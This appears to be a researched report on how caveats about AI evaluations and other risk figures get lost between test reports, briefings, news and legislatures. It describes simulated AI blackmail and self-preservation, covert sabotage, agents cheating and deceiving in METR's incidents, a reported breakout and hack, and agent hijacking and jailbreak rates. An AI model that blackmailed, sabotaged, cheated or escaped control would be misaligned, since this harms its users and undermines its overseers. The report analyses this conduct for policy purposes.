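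Clark then drew a contrast with China: "We can manage this at home, but we can't manage this in China." The per-model results would have complicated that point, because DeepSeek's R1 had blackmailed the executive less often than the model from Clark's own company. That does not show that R1 is safer, since a scenario can expose one model's weaknesses more than another's. But the experiment gave members no evidence that the problem was worse in Chinese models.

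Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, asked about a more extreme test from the same research. He said that when the AI had the chance to let a human die, it "chose to save itself and, essentially, kill the human". Clark replied that Anthropic puts models in "edge-case scenarios" and that "sometimes" they take such actions. Krishnamoorthi pressed him for a yes, and Clark answered, "Correct." Both men were describing events in a simulation, but neither gave a rate or said how many models had behaved this way.

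Neal Dunn, a Republican from Florida, stressed twice that the blackmail had occurred in an experiment. He still asked whether he should worry that his own computer would turn on him and use his banking data, which the experiment could not answer. Clark told him not to worry, because American companies do this research and publish it. Dunn said he was "not sure I feel a lot better". Publishing the research makes Congress more likely to hear about a problem, but it doesn't show that the problem is rare. The commentator Zvi, in *Congress Asks Better Questions*, agreed with Clark's advice but objected that he had not explained why Dunn shouldn't worry. A more accurate answer would have been that nobody knew how often a model would meet such a situation.

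### From "hypothetical" to "experimental examples of super AI"

In a written briefing before the January 8, 2026 debate on AI safety, the House of Lords Library told British peers that models with harmless business goals had resorted to blackmail when "stress tested in a hypothetical corporate environment". The Library also stated that experts agree AI systems cannot currently undermine human control. The briefing gave no blackmail rate and did not explain that the models had no other way to reach their goals, but it made clear that the scenario was hypothetical.

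Lord Goldsmith kept the word "experiment" when he told peers in the debate that an Anthropic system had tried to blackmail its "managing engineer" on learning of its shutdown, according to Hansard (2026), the official record. He called this a glimpse of losing control. The percentages that he and Lord Fairfax quoted were the impressions of Anthropic's chief executive rather than test results, so neither could have a test population or a threshold. Fairfax cited the executive's estimate of a 10 to 25 percent chance that AI will destroy humanity, and Goldsmith cited the executive's remark that "maybe" people understand 3 percent of how AI systems work.

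Three weeks later, Hansard recorded a debate on an international moratorium on superintelligent AI. According to Lovkush, in *A pause on superintelligent AI?*, the Bishop of Hereford told peers that "early experimental examples of super AI" had put their own survival first, even threatening their programmers with blackmail. He called the AI experimental, but Anthropic had tested ordinary commercial models, none of them superintelligent, in an experimental scenario set in an invented company. No programmer had received a threat. The bishop gave this as a reason for a moratorium. The experiment offers some support for his worry about future systems, but he presented it as something early versions of those systems had already done.

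### Why a rate near zero can mislead too

The 2025 rates no longer describe current models. By May 2026, Kutasov and colleagues had reported a blackmail rate near zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But Anthropic had trained that model on invented scenarios similar to the test, and it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did.

In experiments on the older Claude Sonnet 4, the model initially misbehaved in 22 percent of runs, averaged over three tests that included blackmail. Training on a large number of similar scenarios cut that to about 1 percent but did not improve the model's behaviour in separate audits. Training it to advise people about ethical dilemmas worked about as well on the three tests, used a small fraction of the data, and also improved its audit results. A legislator who heard only "the blackmail rate is now 1 percent" could not tell whether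 the model's behaviour had improved beyond the tests.

Anthropic declined to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 in October 2025. The company explained in the document accompanying the release (quoted in Willison, 2025) that the model had often said it was in a test, so Anthropic did not trust the results to represent what the model would do in a real emergency.

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested new scenarios in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. In one, they placed models in a fictional research project that the models objected to on ethical grounds. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 runs. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, acted covertly in one run. Ten other models never did so in 200 runs, although most of them sometimes interfered openly.

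The researchers wrote that 20 runs are enough to show that a behavior recurs, but not to rank models. Gemini committed sabotage in 11 of 20 runs, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 34 to 74 percent. By the Rule of 3, a model with no sabotage in 20 runs could still have a true rate as high as 15 percent. The researchers had also developed the scenario mostly by testing it on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so a low rate for another model may only mean that they had not found the version that would trigger sabotage in that model.

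Another of their experiments shows how much the error rate depends on the prompt's wording. They asked models to judge whether an AI had followed its instructions, using transcripts in which it had refused on ethical grounds, so the correct label was always "non-compliant". When the prompt stated that developers would use this label to train such refusals out of future models, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74 percent of the time. When that one sentence instead stated that developers would train against the "compliant" label, it was wrong 3 percent of the time. A tighter limit on how long the model could reason had lowered the 74 percent rate to 50 percent.

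### Two results that both come to about twelve

In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST in the US Commerce Department, published results from its own tests of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*. Three of the American models came from OpenAI and one from Anthropic.

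In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent will read. NIST reported that agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely than the American frontier models to follow such instructions. Jailbreaking means phrasing a forbidden request so that it gets past a model's safeguards. BABL AI's *U.S. Evaluation Finds China's DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky* reported that in the jailbreaking test, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of malicious requests and the American models with 8 percent.

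The two findings involve different victims, though a reader could easily take them for one because dividing 94 by 8 also gives about 12. A hijacked agent harms its own user, for example by sending their passwords to a stranger, while a jailbroken model helps a user who wants to harm somebody else. An agency choosing software for its own staff should care more about the hijacking result.

Neither result has a base rate. The 94 percent is a share of malicious requests made with a jailbreak, not of everything people ask DeepSeek. The "12 times" comes from attacks in test environments, as the trade publication GovConExec noted, so it can't be used to work out how often attackers target real agents. The missing base rate matters less for comparing products than it did for blackmail, because attackers exist whichever model an agency buys. If the same attacks would reach either product, the more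 resistant one is safer.

The ratio also depends on how many times an attacker can try. In earlier work on hijacking, NIST had suggested that tests with repeated attempts might be more realistic. If a single attempt succeeds 5 percent of the time against an American agent and 60 percent of the time against a DeepSeek agent, the ratio is 12. With 20 independent attempts, the attacker would succeed at least once 64 percent of the time against the American agent and almost always against the DeepSeek agent, so the ratio would fall below two and neither agent would be safe.

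Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the evaluation showed "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI had tested three models from one Chinese company, so its results support a warning about those models but provide no evidence about French or Canadian ones. Lutnick's statement, at least as BABL AI quoted it, included neither the model versions nor the percentages. The figures are in an official release, but it is unclear whether anyone has cited them in a hearing or bill.

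Congress had already seen a much smaller comparison at the June 2025 hearing, where Krishnamoorthi showed that Claude had refused his staff's request for a blog post promoting anorexia and that DeepSeek had written one. Clark agreed that DeepSeek's answer was unacceptable. A single prompt can show that a model is capable of a bad answer, but CAISI's tests were far better evidence that DeepSeek's safeguards were generally weaker. On the day of the hearing, three months before those tests appeared, Krishnamoorthi and the committee's chair introduced a bill to keep Chinese and Russian models out of the federal government. Krishnamoorthi's main argument for it was that DeepSeek stores users' data in China.

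Part of the 2025 evaluation is already out of date. It found that one American model, which Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies as GPT-5 mini, cost 35 percent less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. In 2026, NIST evaluated DeepSeek V4 and found that it cost less than other models of similar capability. This time, CAISI stated that it had committed to its set of benchmarks in advance and had not selected them by their results, which addresses an obvious suspicion about a government testing its rival's products.

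### Forty-four incidents and a campaign

In 2026, METR assessed AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It documented 44 incidents in which agents cheated, exceeded their instructions or deceived the people they worked for. On the hardest test tasks, 16 percent of successful runs involved cheating. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* summarized the findings for policymakers and urged Congress to require such assessments.

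The campaign kept the words "successful" and "hardest", both of which matter. If agents succeeded on a quarter of their attempts at those tasks, cheating in 16 percent of the successes would be 4 percent of all attempts, plus any cheating that failed. The count of 44 incidents has no denominator. These companies use agents for much of their programming, so 44 may be a tiny share of what the agents did. It may also be a small share of the misbehavior, because METR could document only what somebody had noticed.

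The campaign was less careful with its opening claim, that the most capable AI systems "are not behaving as intended". It quoted METR's conclusion that agents had plausible "means, motive, and opportunity" to run without permission, which describes what could happen. It later reported that METR did not think the agents had coherent long-term goals or could take over. It then argued that only "a gap in capability" separates cheating on a task from undermining human oversight. That doesn't follow from METR's finding, because an agent that cheats to finish its work would need a reason to resist control as well as the ability.

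The summary includes other limits that a legislator would need to know about. Only four companies took part, each could withdraw without the public learning of it, and each could redact its own appendix. The campaign used these limits to argue for a law. There is no sign yet that an official document has repeated the 44 or 16 percent figure.

### What one case can justify

One run in which a model blackmails someone proves that its training did not rule this out. The proof doesn't depend on how often it happens, and a test designed to find such a run should be unrepresentative. Crash testers likewise drive cars into walls to learn what a collision does to the people inside, not to estimate the share of journeys that end in a collision.

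In *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself*, the legal scholar Salib (2025) wrote that people had for years mostly treated rogue AI as science fiction, and that now nearly every model tested in the simulations had been willing to attempt blackmail. If the possible harm is very large and a precaution imposes little burden, a legislature can reasonably act before anyone knows how likely the harm is.

A percentage weakens the argument that models can misbehave, because it makes a claim about possibility sound like one about frequency. "Models can resort to blackmail" says only that the behavior is possible, while "models show a 96 percent blackmail rate" sounds like a measure of how often it happens, even to a listener who knows that the test was artificial. The figure is still informative, since a behavior that appears in 96 of 100 runs is not a fluke of one conversation, but a speaker who uses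 it also has to explain what those runs had in common. Frequency also matters when a precaution is expensive. A moratorium would cost far more than a testing program, so justifying it requires either a higher probability of harm or a much worse harm.

Since then, legislators have had real incidents to cite. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a controlled environment and hacked another company. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran then introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the government order developers to shut down or slow dangerous models, according to the Washington Examiner's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*. Moran had been at the hearing where Clark described the blackmail test. Lieu argued in a statement published by his office that powerful AI systems "can go rogue", which one incident is enough to support. In August,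 after Anthropic had disclosed similar incidents, Democratic lawmakers wrote in a letter that Congress must act and that these incidents might be a "canary in the coal mine", according to Common Dreams. Like Lieu, they warned of what could follow and made no claim about how often such incidents happen.

An earlier Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would set up a Department of Energy program to collect data on "the likelihood of adverse AI incidents", including loss of control, according to a memo quoted by PYMNTS. More tests in invented scenarios would not measure that likelihood, and a list of real incidents would provide only a count, like METR's 44. To calculate a rate, the department would also need developers to report how many tasks their agents had carried out.

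## Research on why caveats drop out as findings are passed on

Police forces, ministers, journalists and campaigners have all dropped caveats from accuracy figures, sometimes when the caveat would have helped their case. Few researchers have studied this loss in AI evaluations, but others have studied it in companies, weapons programs and health news, and in experiments where people pass information along a chain.

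### Conclusions without their evidence

Most people in a large organization never see the raw evidence. An analyst studies it, draws a conclusion and sends only the conclusion to the next office. March and Simon (1993) called this "uncertainty absorption" in *Organizations*, first published in 1958. The next office cannot judge how strong the evidence was, so it has to trust the analyst. No organization could function if everyone reread all the evidence, but the practice gives a lot of influence to whoever summarizes the evidence first.

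For example, POST's briefing for MPs on facial recognition reported "no difference in performance" between groups without mentioning that the finding on false matches depended on seven people.

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie found a related pattern when he studied how people judged the accuracy of American nuclear missiles. He described it in a 1990 book and again in a chapter, "The Certainty Trough" (MacKenzie, 1998). The people who produce a result know its weak points and have some doubts. Those who rely on the result without having produced it are the most confident. Opponents of the technology, or supporters of a rival one, have the most doubts. On a graph of uncertainty against distance from the research, the confident users are in a dip, the "certainty trough".

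The debate about British police cameras fits MacKenzie's graph well. Mansfield, who ran the test, told MPs that nobody could ever show there was no bias. Philp, who wanted the police to use the cameras, said the laboratory had tested them "definitively". Fussey, a critic, called the evidence weak. COMPAS fits less well because its developer "unequivocally" rejected the charge of racial bias, and a company that sells its own tool both produces the evidence and relies on it. The graph also combines closeness to the research with attitude to the technology, so it describes who feels certain better than it explains why.

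### What survives a chain of conversations

Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015), in *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, measured how much information people lose when they pass it on. They formed 15 chains of about ten people each. The first person in each chain spent 18 minutes reading six media articles about triclosan, a controversial antibacterial chemical, then discussed it with the second person, who discussed it with the third, and so on. The researchers identified 61 pieces of information in the conversations and tracked each one.

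In a typical chain, the first person mentioned 30 pieces of information. The second passed on 13, and only three reached the end, all distorted. People along the chain also added seven new pieces, two of which reached the end.

The losses were heaviest at the start. After that, each remaining piece of information had about a 20 percent chance of disappearing at every step. Even at that lower rate, only about a third of the information would survive the five steps from test report to statute. The researchers found no significant difference in loss between kinds of information, such as side effects and personal anecdotes. They did not track caveats separately, but at this rate most caveats would disappear even if people were no more likely to drop them than other information.

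People were more likely to pass on opinions than facts. Those who thought triclosan was dangerous tended to leave out reassuring statements and add alarming ones, although the correlation was weak (0.25). Listeners then moved their view of the risk about 45 percent of the way toward the tone of what they had heard.

The participants were talking from memory about a chemical they did not know, whereas an official can usually look at the report again. *Bad News Has Wings* (Jagiello and Hills, 2018) tested whether seeing the source again helps. The study ran 14 chains in which people wrote messages to each other, half about nuclear power and half about food additives. The first person in each chain read articles with equal numbers of positive and negative statements. At the sixth position, each chain split in two. One person received only the previous message, and another also received the original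 articles.

Seeing the articles cut the rate of distortion from 61 to 20 percent. But on nuclear power, messages in both branches remained more negative than the first messages, and the branches did not differ significantly from each other. Jagiello and Hills concluded that the original information was ineffective against the bias. Their evidence is weak, because the comparison had only seven people in each branch and could easily have missed a moderate improvement. Still, an official who attaches the full test report to a slanted briefing may correct its factual errors but leave readers with the same slanted impression. Prior knowledge seemed to help more, since people who knew more about the topic wrote less negative messages.

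### Press releases and the news

Participants in these chains gained nothing by exaggerating, whereas press offices want coverage. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases from 20 leading British universities with the journal articles they announced and with 668 news stories. A statement counted as exaggerated if it went further than the journal article.

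| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases that contained it | News stories, if the release contained it | News stories, if the release did not | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More direct advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% | 6.5 |
| Stronger claims of cause and effect | 33% | 81% | 18% | 20 |
| Applying animal or laboratory results to people | 36% | 86% | 10% | 56 |

The odds ratios are easy to misread because they compare odds, the number of exaggerated stories divided by the number of others, rather than percentages. Exaggerated claims about causes appeared in 81 percent of stories after an exaggerated press release and 18 percent otherwise, so they were 4.5 times as common. The odds rose about twentyfold, from 0.2 to 4.3.

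Much of the exaggeration in the news was therefore already in the universities' press releases, which scientists normally approve. Exaggeration also did not clearly increase coverage. Of the releases that exaggerated a causal claim, 57 percent led to at least one news story, compared with 50 percent of the others, and chance could explain the difference. However, the study cannot prove that the releases caused the exaggeration in the news, because press officers and journalists may have independently exaggerated the same findings.

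Press offices may have responded to the criticism. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* reports that 28 percent of releases overstated causation in 2014, compared with 13 percent in 2015, after Sumner and colleagues had published their results. The confidence intervals overlap, so the true change could be much smaller.

### A randomized trial of caveats

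Members of the same research group then tried to get caveats into the news. In *Claims of causality in health news* (2019), Adams, Challenger and colleagues received 312 draft press releases from nine British press offices and chose at random which changes to suggest. For some releases, they suggested a sentence on whether the study could show cause and effect, such as one explaining that an observational study could not prove that wine causes cancer. The press offices were free to refuse the changes.

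Such caveats appeared in 15 percent of the news stories in the groups where the researchers had suggested adding one to press releases, and in 10 percent of the others. The difference was not statistically significant. But the trial was a weak test, because press offices rejected about two-fifths of the suggestions and had already written similar caveats into some of the comparison groups' releases.

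The researchers therefore also compared the press releases as published. When a release included a caveat about cause and effect, 20 percent of the resulting stories did too, compared with under 1 percent when it did not. This comparison is no longer randomized, and press offices that publish caveats may differ from others in ways that affect the news. Still, the most likely explanation is that journalists use what is in the release. If so, leaving a caveat out of a press release almost guarantees that it will be missing from the news.

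The randomized trial does not support press officers' common fear that caveats put journalists off, though it can't rule out a small loss of coverage. Of the releases with a suggested statement, 53 percent received coverage, against 56 percent of the rest, and the difference was not significant. Among the releases as published, 66 percent of those with a statement received coverage, against 52 percent of those without.

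These results probably apply in part to AI evaluations. The University of Essex's press release on London's cameras included the main caveat, but only some news outlets kept it. However, a police force announcing results for its own cameras has more to lose from a caveat than a university announcing a study about wine, so its press office might refuse more often to include one. The trial tested a sentence about causes, whereas a threshold or base rate might be harder to fit into a news story.

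### Officials and confidence intervals

A caveat can also reach a decision-maker and have no effect. For *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) ran experiments with the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank on how policymakers, practitioners and researchers respond to evaluations of development programs. Participants gave too little weight to confidence intervals, a bias that Vivalt and Coville called "variance neglect". Participants also changed their minds more readily when results exceeded their expectations than when results fell short.

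A simple case shows what a confidence interval should do. Suppose an official expects a program to raise school attendance by 2 percentage points, and a study finds an increase of 6. The standard rule for combining two estimates is

new estimate = old estimate + w × (study result − old estimate)

where w is the old estimate's variance divided by the sum of both variances. If the official's guess and the study are equally uncertain, w is one half, and the new estimate is 4 points. If the study's margin of error is three times as wide as the official's, w is only one tenth, and the new estimate is 2.4. An official who ignored the margin of error would move just as far in both cases.

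A minister with the same bias would react to METR's time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 much as if the interval ran from 11 to 13 hours instead of from 5 to 66. However, the experiments were about development aid, and an unfamiliar unit such as a time horizon might make people either more cautious or more reliant on the headline number.

In 2012 the Royal Statistical Society published the results of a basic probability test, in which it asked 97 British MPs how likely a fair coin is to land heads twice in a row. Only 40 percent gave the correct answer, 25 percent. When the society asked about 100 MPs the same question a decade later, around half got it right.

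MPs in the later survey were also told that a virus test has a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 and asked how likely a person who tests positive is to have the virus. Only about one in six recognized that the question does not give enough information, because the answer also depends on how common the virus is among the people tested and what share of infections the test catches. Philp made the same mistake when he took the false positive rate of police cameras for the share of stops that would be wrong.

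Surveys like these probably underestimate what MPs can do with a briefing and time to think. But MPs often have neither in a debate, and a colleague who makes the same mistake won't correct them.

### Lack of skill or motive

Politicians may also misread a number because they dislike what it implies. *The Role of Evidence in Politics* (Baekgaard and colleagues, 2019) tested this in experiments with 954 Danish local politicians, who were shown tables of user satisfaction with two service providers. Some tables gave the providers neutral labels, while others identified one as public and the other as private. The arithmetic was equally hard either way, which separated this motive from a lack of skill. Across the experiments, participants were more likely to misread a table if the correct answer conflicted with their views on public and private services.

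The researchers had expected more evidence to reduce this bias, but it made politicians rely more on their prior attitudes. *Motivated Reasoning and Policy Information* (Christensen and Moynihan, 2020) later reported experiments in which politicians who had to justify their answers also relied more on their attitudes and less on the data. These are among the few studies with elected politicians as participants, so they are more relevant to legislatures than the research on press releases. But attitudes to private schools often follow party lines, and it is unclear whether politicians have equally firm views about an AI evaluation.

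Whether mistakes help or hurt a person's argument gives some clue to their cause. If people lacked only skill, their mistakes would hurt their argument about as often as they helped it. The London Assembly's motion in favor of the cameras left out the total number of alerts, which looks like careless copying because that number would have helped its case. Big Brother Watch used the share of false alerts for years, then switched measures when that share fell below 1 percent, which looks more like a motivated choice. Philp's comparison with stop and search could reflect either lack of skill or motive, since he used the wrong denominator and the error strengthened his case.

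Statistical training might prevent the first kind of mistake but would do less to prevent the second. If a politician has a motive to misread a figure, an opponent with the same table is more likely to correct the error than training is.

### AI summaries as a new link

Officials and journalists can now ask an AI model to summarize a long report. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) tested whether such summaries keep the limits of a finding. They compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts and looked for three changes: dropping the numbers or the group a result applied to, changing the past tense to the present, and turning a finding into a recommendation.

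One study found that two doses of the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. A summary generated by Meta's LLaMA 3.3 described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients, leaving out the doses, the placebo and the 26 weeks. Accuracy figures lose their thresholds and test conditions in a similar way.

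Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad claim of this kind. When ChatGPT-4o summarized them, 65 of its summaries contained one, and 80 did when the researchers told it to avoid inaccuracies. Across the models, that instruction nearly doubled the odds of a broad claim. When several models summarized full medical articles, the odds that a summary contained a broad claim were almost five times as high as for summaries of the same articles that experts had written for doctors.

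The measure is strict, since changing "did not increase" to "does not increase" counts as a broader claim even if the evidence supports it. The human summarizers were specialists, and a university press office might have done worse. The Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the originals, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet made broad claims in 40 of its summaries of those 100 abstracts, twice the number of abstracts that made such claims.

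All of those models are now old, but newer ones still have the problem. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked five models, most of them small, to rewrite single sentences from scientific papers and X-ray reports. The models changed how certain the sentence sounded in up to 75 percent of cases, and most were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the certainty as to lower it. The rates were highest when the researchers asked for the style of a newspaper report.

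The share of medical sentences that sounded more certain rose from 20 percent after one paraphrase by a small Claude 4.5 model to 40 percent after five. Another AI model judged certainty. It agreed with the average human judgment more than a typical person did, but people often disagreed about which sentence sounded more certain, so the percentages are rough.

In a related test, Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, asked leading models of late 2026, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, whether anyone had already studied each of 40 research questions taken from newly accepted papers. In 43 cases, the models described an earlier paper as almost answering the question, and 34 of those descriptions were wrong. When he asked the models to check the papers separately, they rejected 31 of the 34.

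The models could therefore usually detect the overstatement, but still made it in an ordinary answer. Across 22 models, the more capable ones judged more accurately whether a question was new, but had a larger gap between that judgment and what they wrote when asked normally. A staff member who switches to a better model may therefore not get a more careful summary, even if the model is better at interpreting research. Asking the model to check each claim against the source seems more promising.

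Not every test has found a problem. *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts* found that GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 did not differ significantly from human experts at summarizing a medical consensus on knee rehabilitation. It covered only one consensus, and a consensus statement may be easier to summarize faithfully than a set of error rates because its authors have already agreed on the wording of the conclusions.

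*Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that, in some fields, an AI model rated a paper's main result as stronger when given the abstract than when given the discussion section. The test used one model and a few journals from a single publisher, but official reports carry a similar risk. The Home Office's summary of the police database test, for example, left out how often the software suggested the wrong person, so an AI model given only that summary could not have provided the figure to an MP.

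## Experiments on formats that keep base rates and uncertainty

Readers can misunderstand a result even when a summary includes every number they need. Researchers, mostly in medicine, have therefore shown people the same result in different forms. A better form might help readers understand the result, change their decisions, or help them keep its caveats when they repeat it. The experiments mostly measured understanding and decisions, but whether a figure's caveats survive from a test report to a parliamentary debate depends on how people repeat it.

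### Eight women out of 103

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, gave 60 students in Salzburg 15 problems in different versions. One was about breast cancer screening. In the probability version, a woman of 40 has a 1 percent chance of having breast cancer. If she has it, the chance of a positive mammogram is 80 percent, and if she doesn't, it is 9.6 percent. The students had to work out the chance that a woman with a positive mammogram has cancer, which is the precision of the test:

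(0.01 × 0.80) ÷ (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) = 0.078, or about 8 percent

The frequency version describes 1,000 women, ten of whom have breast cancer. Eight of those ten get a positive mammogram, and so do 95 of the 990 women without cancer. The chance that a woman with a positive mammogram has cancer is therefore 8 ÷ (8 + 95), the same 8 percent. Psychologists use the term "natural frequencies" for counts like these, which all come from one stated population.

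Across the 15 problems, the students got 16 percent right when the information was given as probabilities and 46 percent when it was given as natural frequencies. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage accepted an answer only if the written working also showed a valid method, so lucky guesses did not count.

Others have repeated the comparison with people who use such numbers at work. Hoffrage, Krauss and colleagues (2015) tested medical students in *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*, and *Natural frequencies facilitate diagnostic inferences of managers* tested managers. *Improving patient understanding of prenatal screening tests* used results that expectant parents might receive. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018) cite averages from a meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*.

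| Correct answers | Probabilities or percentages | Natural frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Students in Salzburg | 16% | 46% |
| Medical students | 7% | 45% |
| Managers | 20% | 39% |
| Prenatal test results | almost none | almost 30% |
| Average in the meta-analysis | 4% | 24% |

In a study by Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999), physicians given natural frequencies answered correctly 46 percent of the time, no more often than the students in Salzburg. Hoffrage and colleagues write that researchers have found the same benefit from natural frequencies in law.

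The benefit is large and consistent, but on average three readers in four still got the answer wrong. Weber and colleagues found that many people turned the counts back into percentages before calculating. A diagram helps somewhat. In *Natural frequency trees improve diagnostic efficiency in Bayesian reasoning*, 42 percent of answers were right when people read natural frequencies as text, and 60 percent when a tree diagram split the population into branches. Even with the tree, the typical reader needed almost three minutes for one problem. MPs will not do that calculation during a debate, so a report should print the precision if readers are meant to know it.

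Readers also don't notice which format helps them. In the prenatal study, people rated percentages and natural frequencies about equally useful, although almost nobody could draw the right conclusion from the percentages. An official therefore can't find out which format a committee understands by asking which one it prefers.

### Why counts help

Psychologists agree that natural frequencies help but disagree about why. Navarrete and Mandel (2016) write in *Improving Bayesian Reasoning* that Kahneman and Tversky, known for documenting errors in people's judgments of probability, had already noted the advantage of frequencies. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage gave an evolutionary explanation, arguing that people have always learned by counting events, whereas percentages came into common use only in the 19th century.

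A rival explanation is that counts help because they show which group is part of which. A reader can see that the eight women with cancer are among the 103 who tested positive. *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* also stresses that natural frequencies make clear how the part relates to the whole.

Counts also simplify the arithmetic, which accounts for some of the benefit. In another version of the problems, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage gave students only the two probabilities they needed, which for the mammogram were a 10.3 percent chance of a positive result and a 0.8 percent chance of a positive result together with cancer. The share of correct answers rose from 16 to 28 percent. With the equivalent two counts, it was 50 percent, so simpler arithmetic cannot be the whole explanation.

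Writing "1 percent of women" instead of "a woman has a 1 percent chance" made no difference. In a second study, 15 students produced 60 correct solutions with the first wording and 66 with the second. The numbers apparently have to be counts from a single population to help readers.

Many official figures look like natural frequencies but fail this test. For example, the police cameras' false positive rate of 1 in 6,000 and their true positive rate are calculated from different groups of people, so a reader cannot combine them directly.

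Natural frequencies also help in a way that does not depend on readers' arithmetic, because they require the writer to state the base rate, which was missing from most of the official figures for facial recognition. To finish a sentence that begins "of 100,000 people who walk past the camera", the writer has to find or assume a number for those on the watchlist.

### One-page tables of benefits and harms

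American drug advertisements must list side effects but usually don't state how well the drug works. Two physicians, Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin, designed a one-page table that adds this information. *The Drug Facts Box* (Schwartz and Woloshin, 2013) describes one for Abilify, which doctors add to an antidepressant that has not worked well enough. Abilify's advertisement gave no figures for the drug's benefit. The box shows that 11 more patients in every 100 improved substantially with Abilify than with a placebo, and that 21 more in every 100 developed severe restlessness.

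In one of their trials, 231 people saw advertisements for two heartburn drugs. Of those who also got the boxes, 68 percent chose the better drug, compared with 31 percent of those who saw the standard advertisements. Dartmouth Medicine, their university's magazine, reported that 70 percent of people with the boxes recognized that one drug was "a lot more effective", compared with 8 percent of those without them.

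These results show that people can use such numbers, which the US drug regulator had doubted. It is unclear whether the table itself helped, because the comparison group got the standard information, which usually leaves out how well a drug works. Schwartz and Woloshin declared a financial interest as co-founders and shareholders of the company Informulary.

In *Risk communication in tables versus text*, Brick, McDowell and Freeman (2020) gave 2,305 people in Britain the same facts about either a flu vaccine or antibiotics for ear infections, presented as text or as a table called a fact box. Fact box readers answered 80 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 70 percent for text readers. The gain was similar at every level of education. The format did not change decisions, as 63 percent of fact box readers and 61 percent of text readers would have recommended the treatment to a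 relative.

A change of format may not even improve understanding. The review *Effect of different visual presentations on the comprehension of prognostic information* found three studies that compared tables with text. Tables were clearly better in one and made no significant difference in the other two.

Schwartz and Woloshin removed natural frequencies from their fact boxes after a trial with 2,944 people, in which percentages alone worked as well as percentages with frequencies, and sometimes better. This result seems to contradict the research on mammograms, but the students in Salzburg had to calculate a number, whereas readers of a fact box only have to look one up. Natural frequencies probably matter most when a report leaves readers to calculate the precision themselves.

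In another trial of the same size, Schwartz and Woloshin tested caveats in words. Among participants who read a brief explanation about the safety of newly approved drugs, 53 percent chose an older drug that worked equally well, compared with 34 percent of those who did not read it. A caveat can therefore change a decision, at least when people read it just before they choose.

Counts can also mislead, because readers may mistake the denominator for the sample size. About 8 percent of the people who left comments in Brick's study wrote about the sample size, often complaining that 100 or 1,000 people were too few. The fact box had stated results "out of 100" or "out of 1,000" to make them easy to compare, but the medical reviews behind it covered many more patients. Readers of a camera result "per 100,000 people" could instead overestimate the sample, believing that the police had tested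 the system on 100,000 people.

### How good the evidence is

Medical reviewers use a similar format, the summary-of-findings table. It lists the risk of each outcome with and without a treatment and, as a caveat, rates the quality of the evidence. *The effectiveness and acceptability of evidence synthesis summary formats*, a review for groups that write clinical guidelines, found mixed results on understanding. In one small trial, 87 percent of people given a review with the table could find the risk for treated patients, compared with 11 percent of those given the same review without it. In another trial, a redesigned table produced about 62 percent more correct answers about the quality of the evidence than the standard one. Two further studies found no significant difference between formats. Researchers wrote their own questions for each study, so the largest gains may partly reflect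 questions that suited the table being tested.

Guideline panels have time to study the evidence and a duty to weigh it. *What policymakers want* (Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos, 2026) tested how much evidence matters to people in American local government. Each of 1,713 participants saw four pairs of invented programs for problems such as evictions or youth crime. A 15-row table described each pair, and participants chose which program, if any, to recommend. The study varied the table's entries at random to measure each row's influence on the choice.

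| Change in the table | Change in the chance of a recommendation |
|---|---|
| Large effect instead of none | +28 percentage points |
| Favorable instead of unfavorable political conditions | +8.9 |
| Statistically significant result instead of a nonsignificant one | +4.2 |
| 5,000 people in the evaluation instead of 20 | +3.2 |
| Randomized experiment instead of a focus group | +2.2, not significant |

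The evaluation method, sample size and statistical significance had very little influence on participants when the table included them. Some participants read about significance in plain words, and others saw technical measures such as p-values. Participants gave a large effect about the same weight whether it came from a randomized experiment or from a group discussion. A large effect also made them rate the evaluation as more trustworthy.

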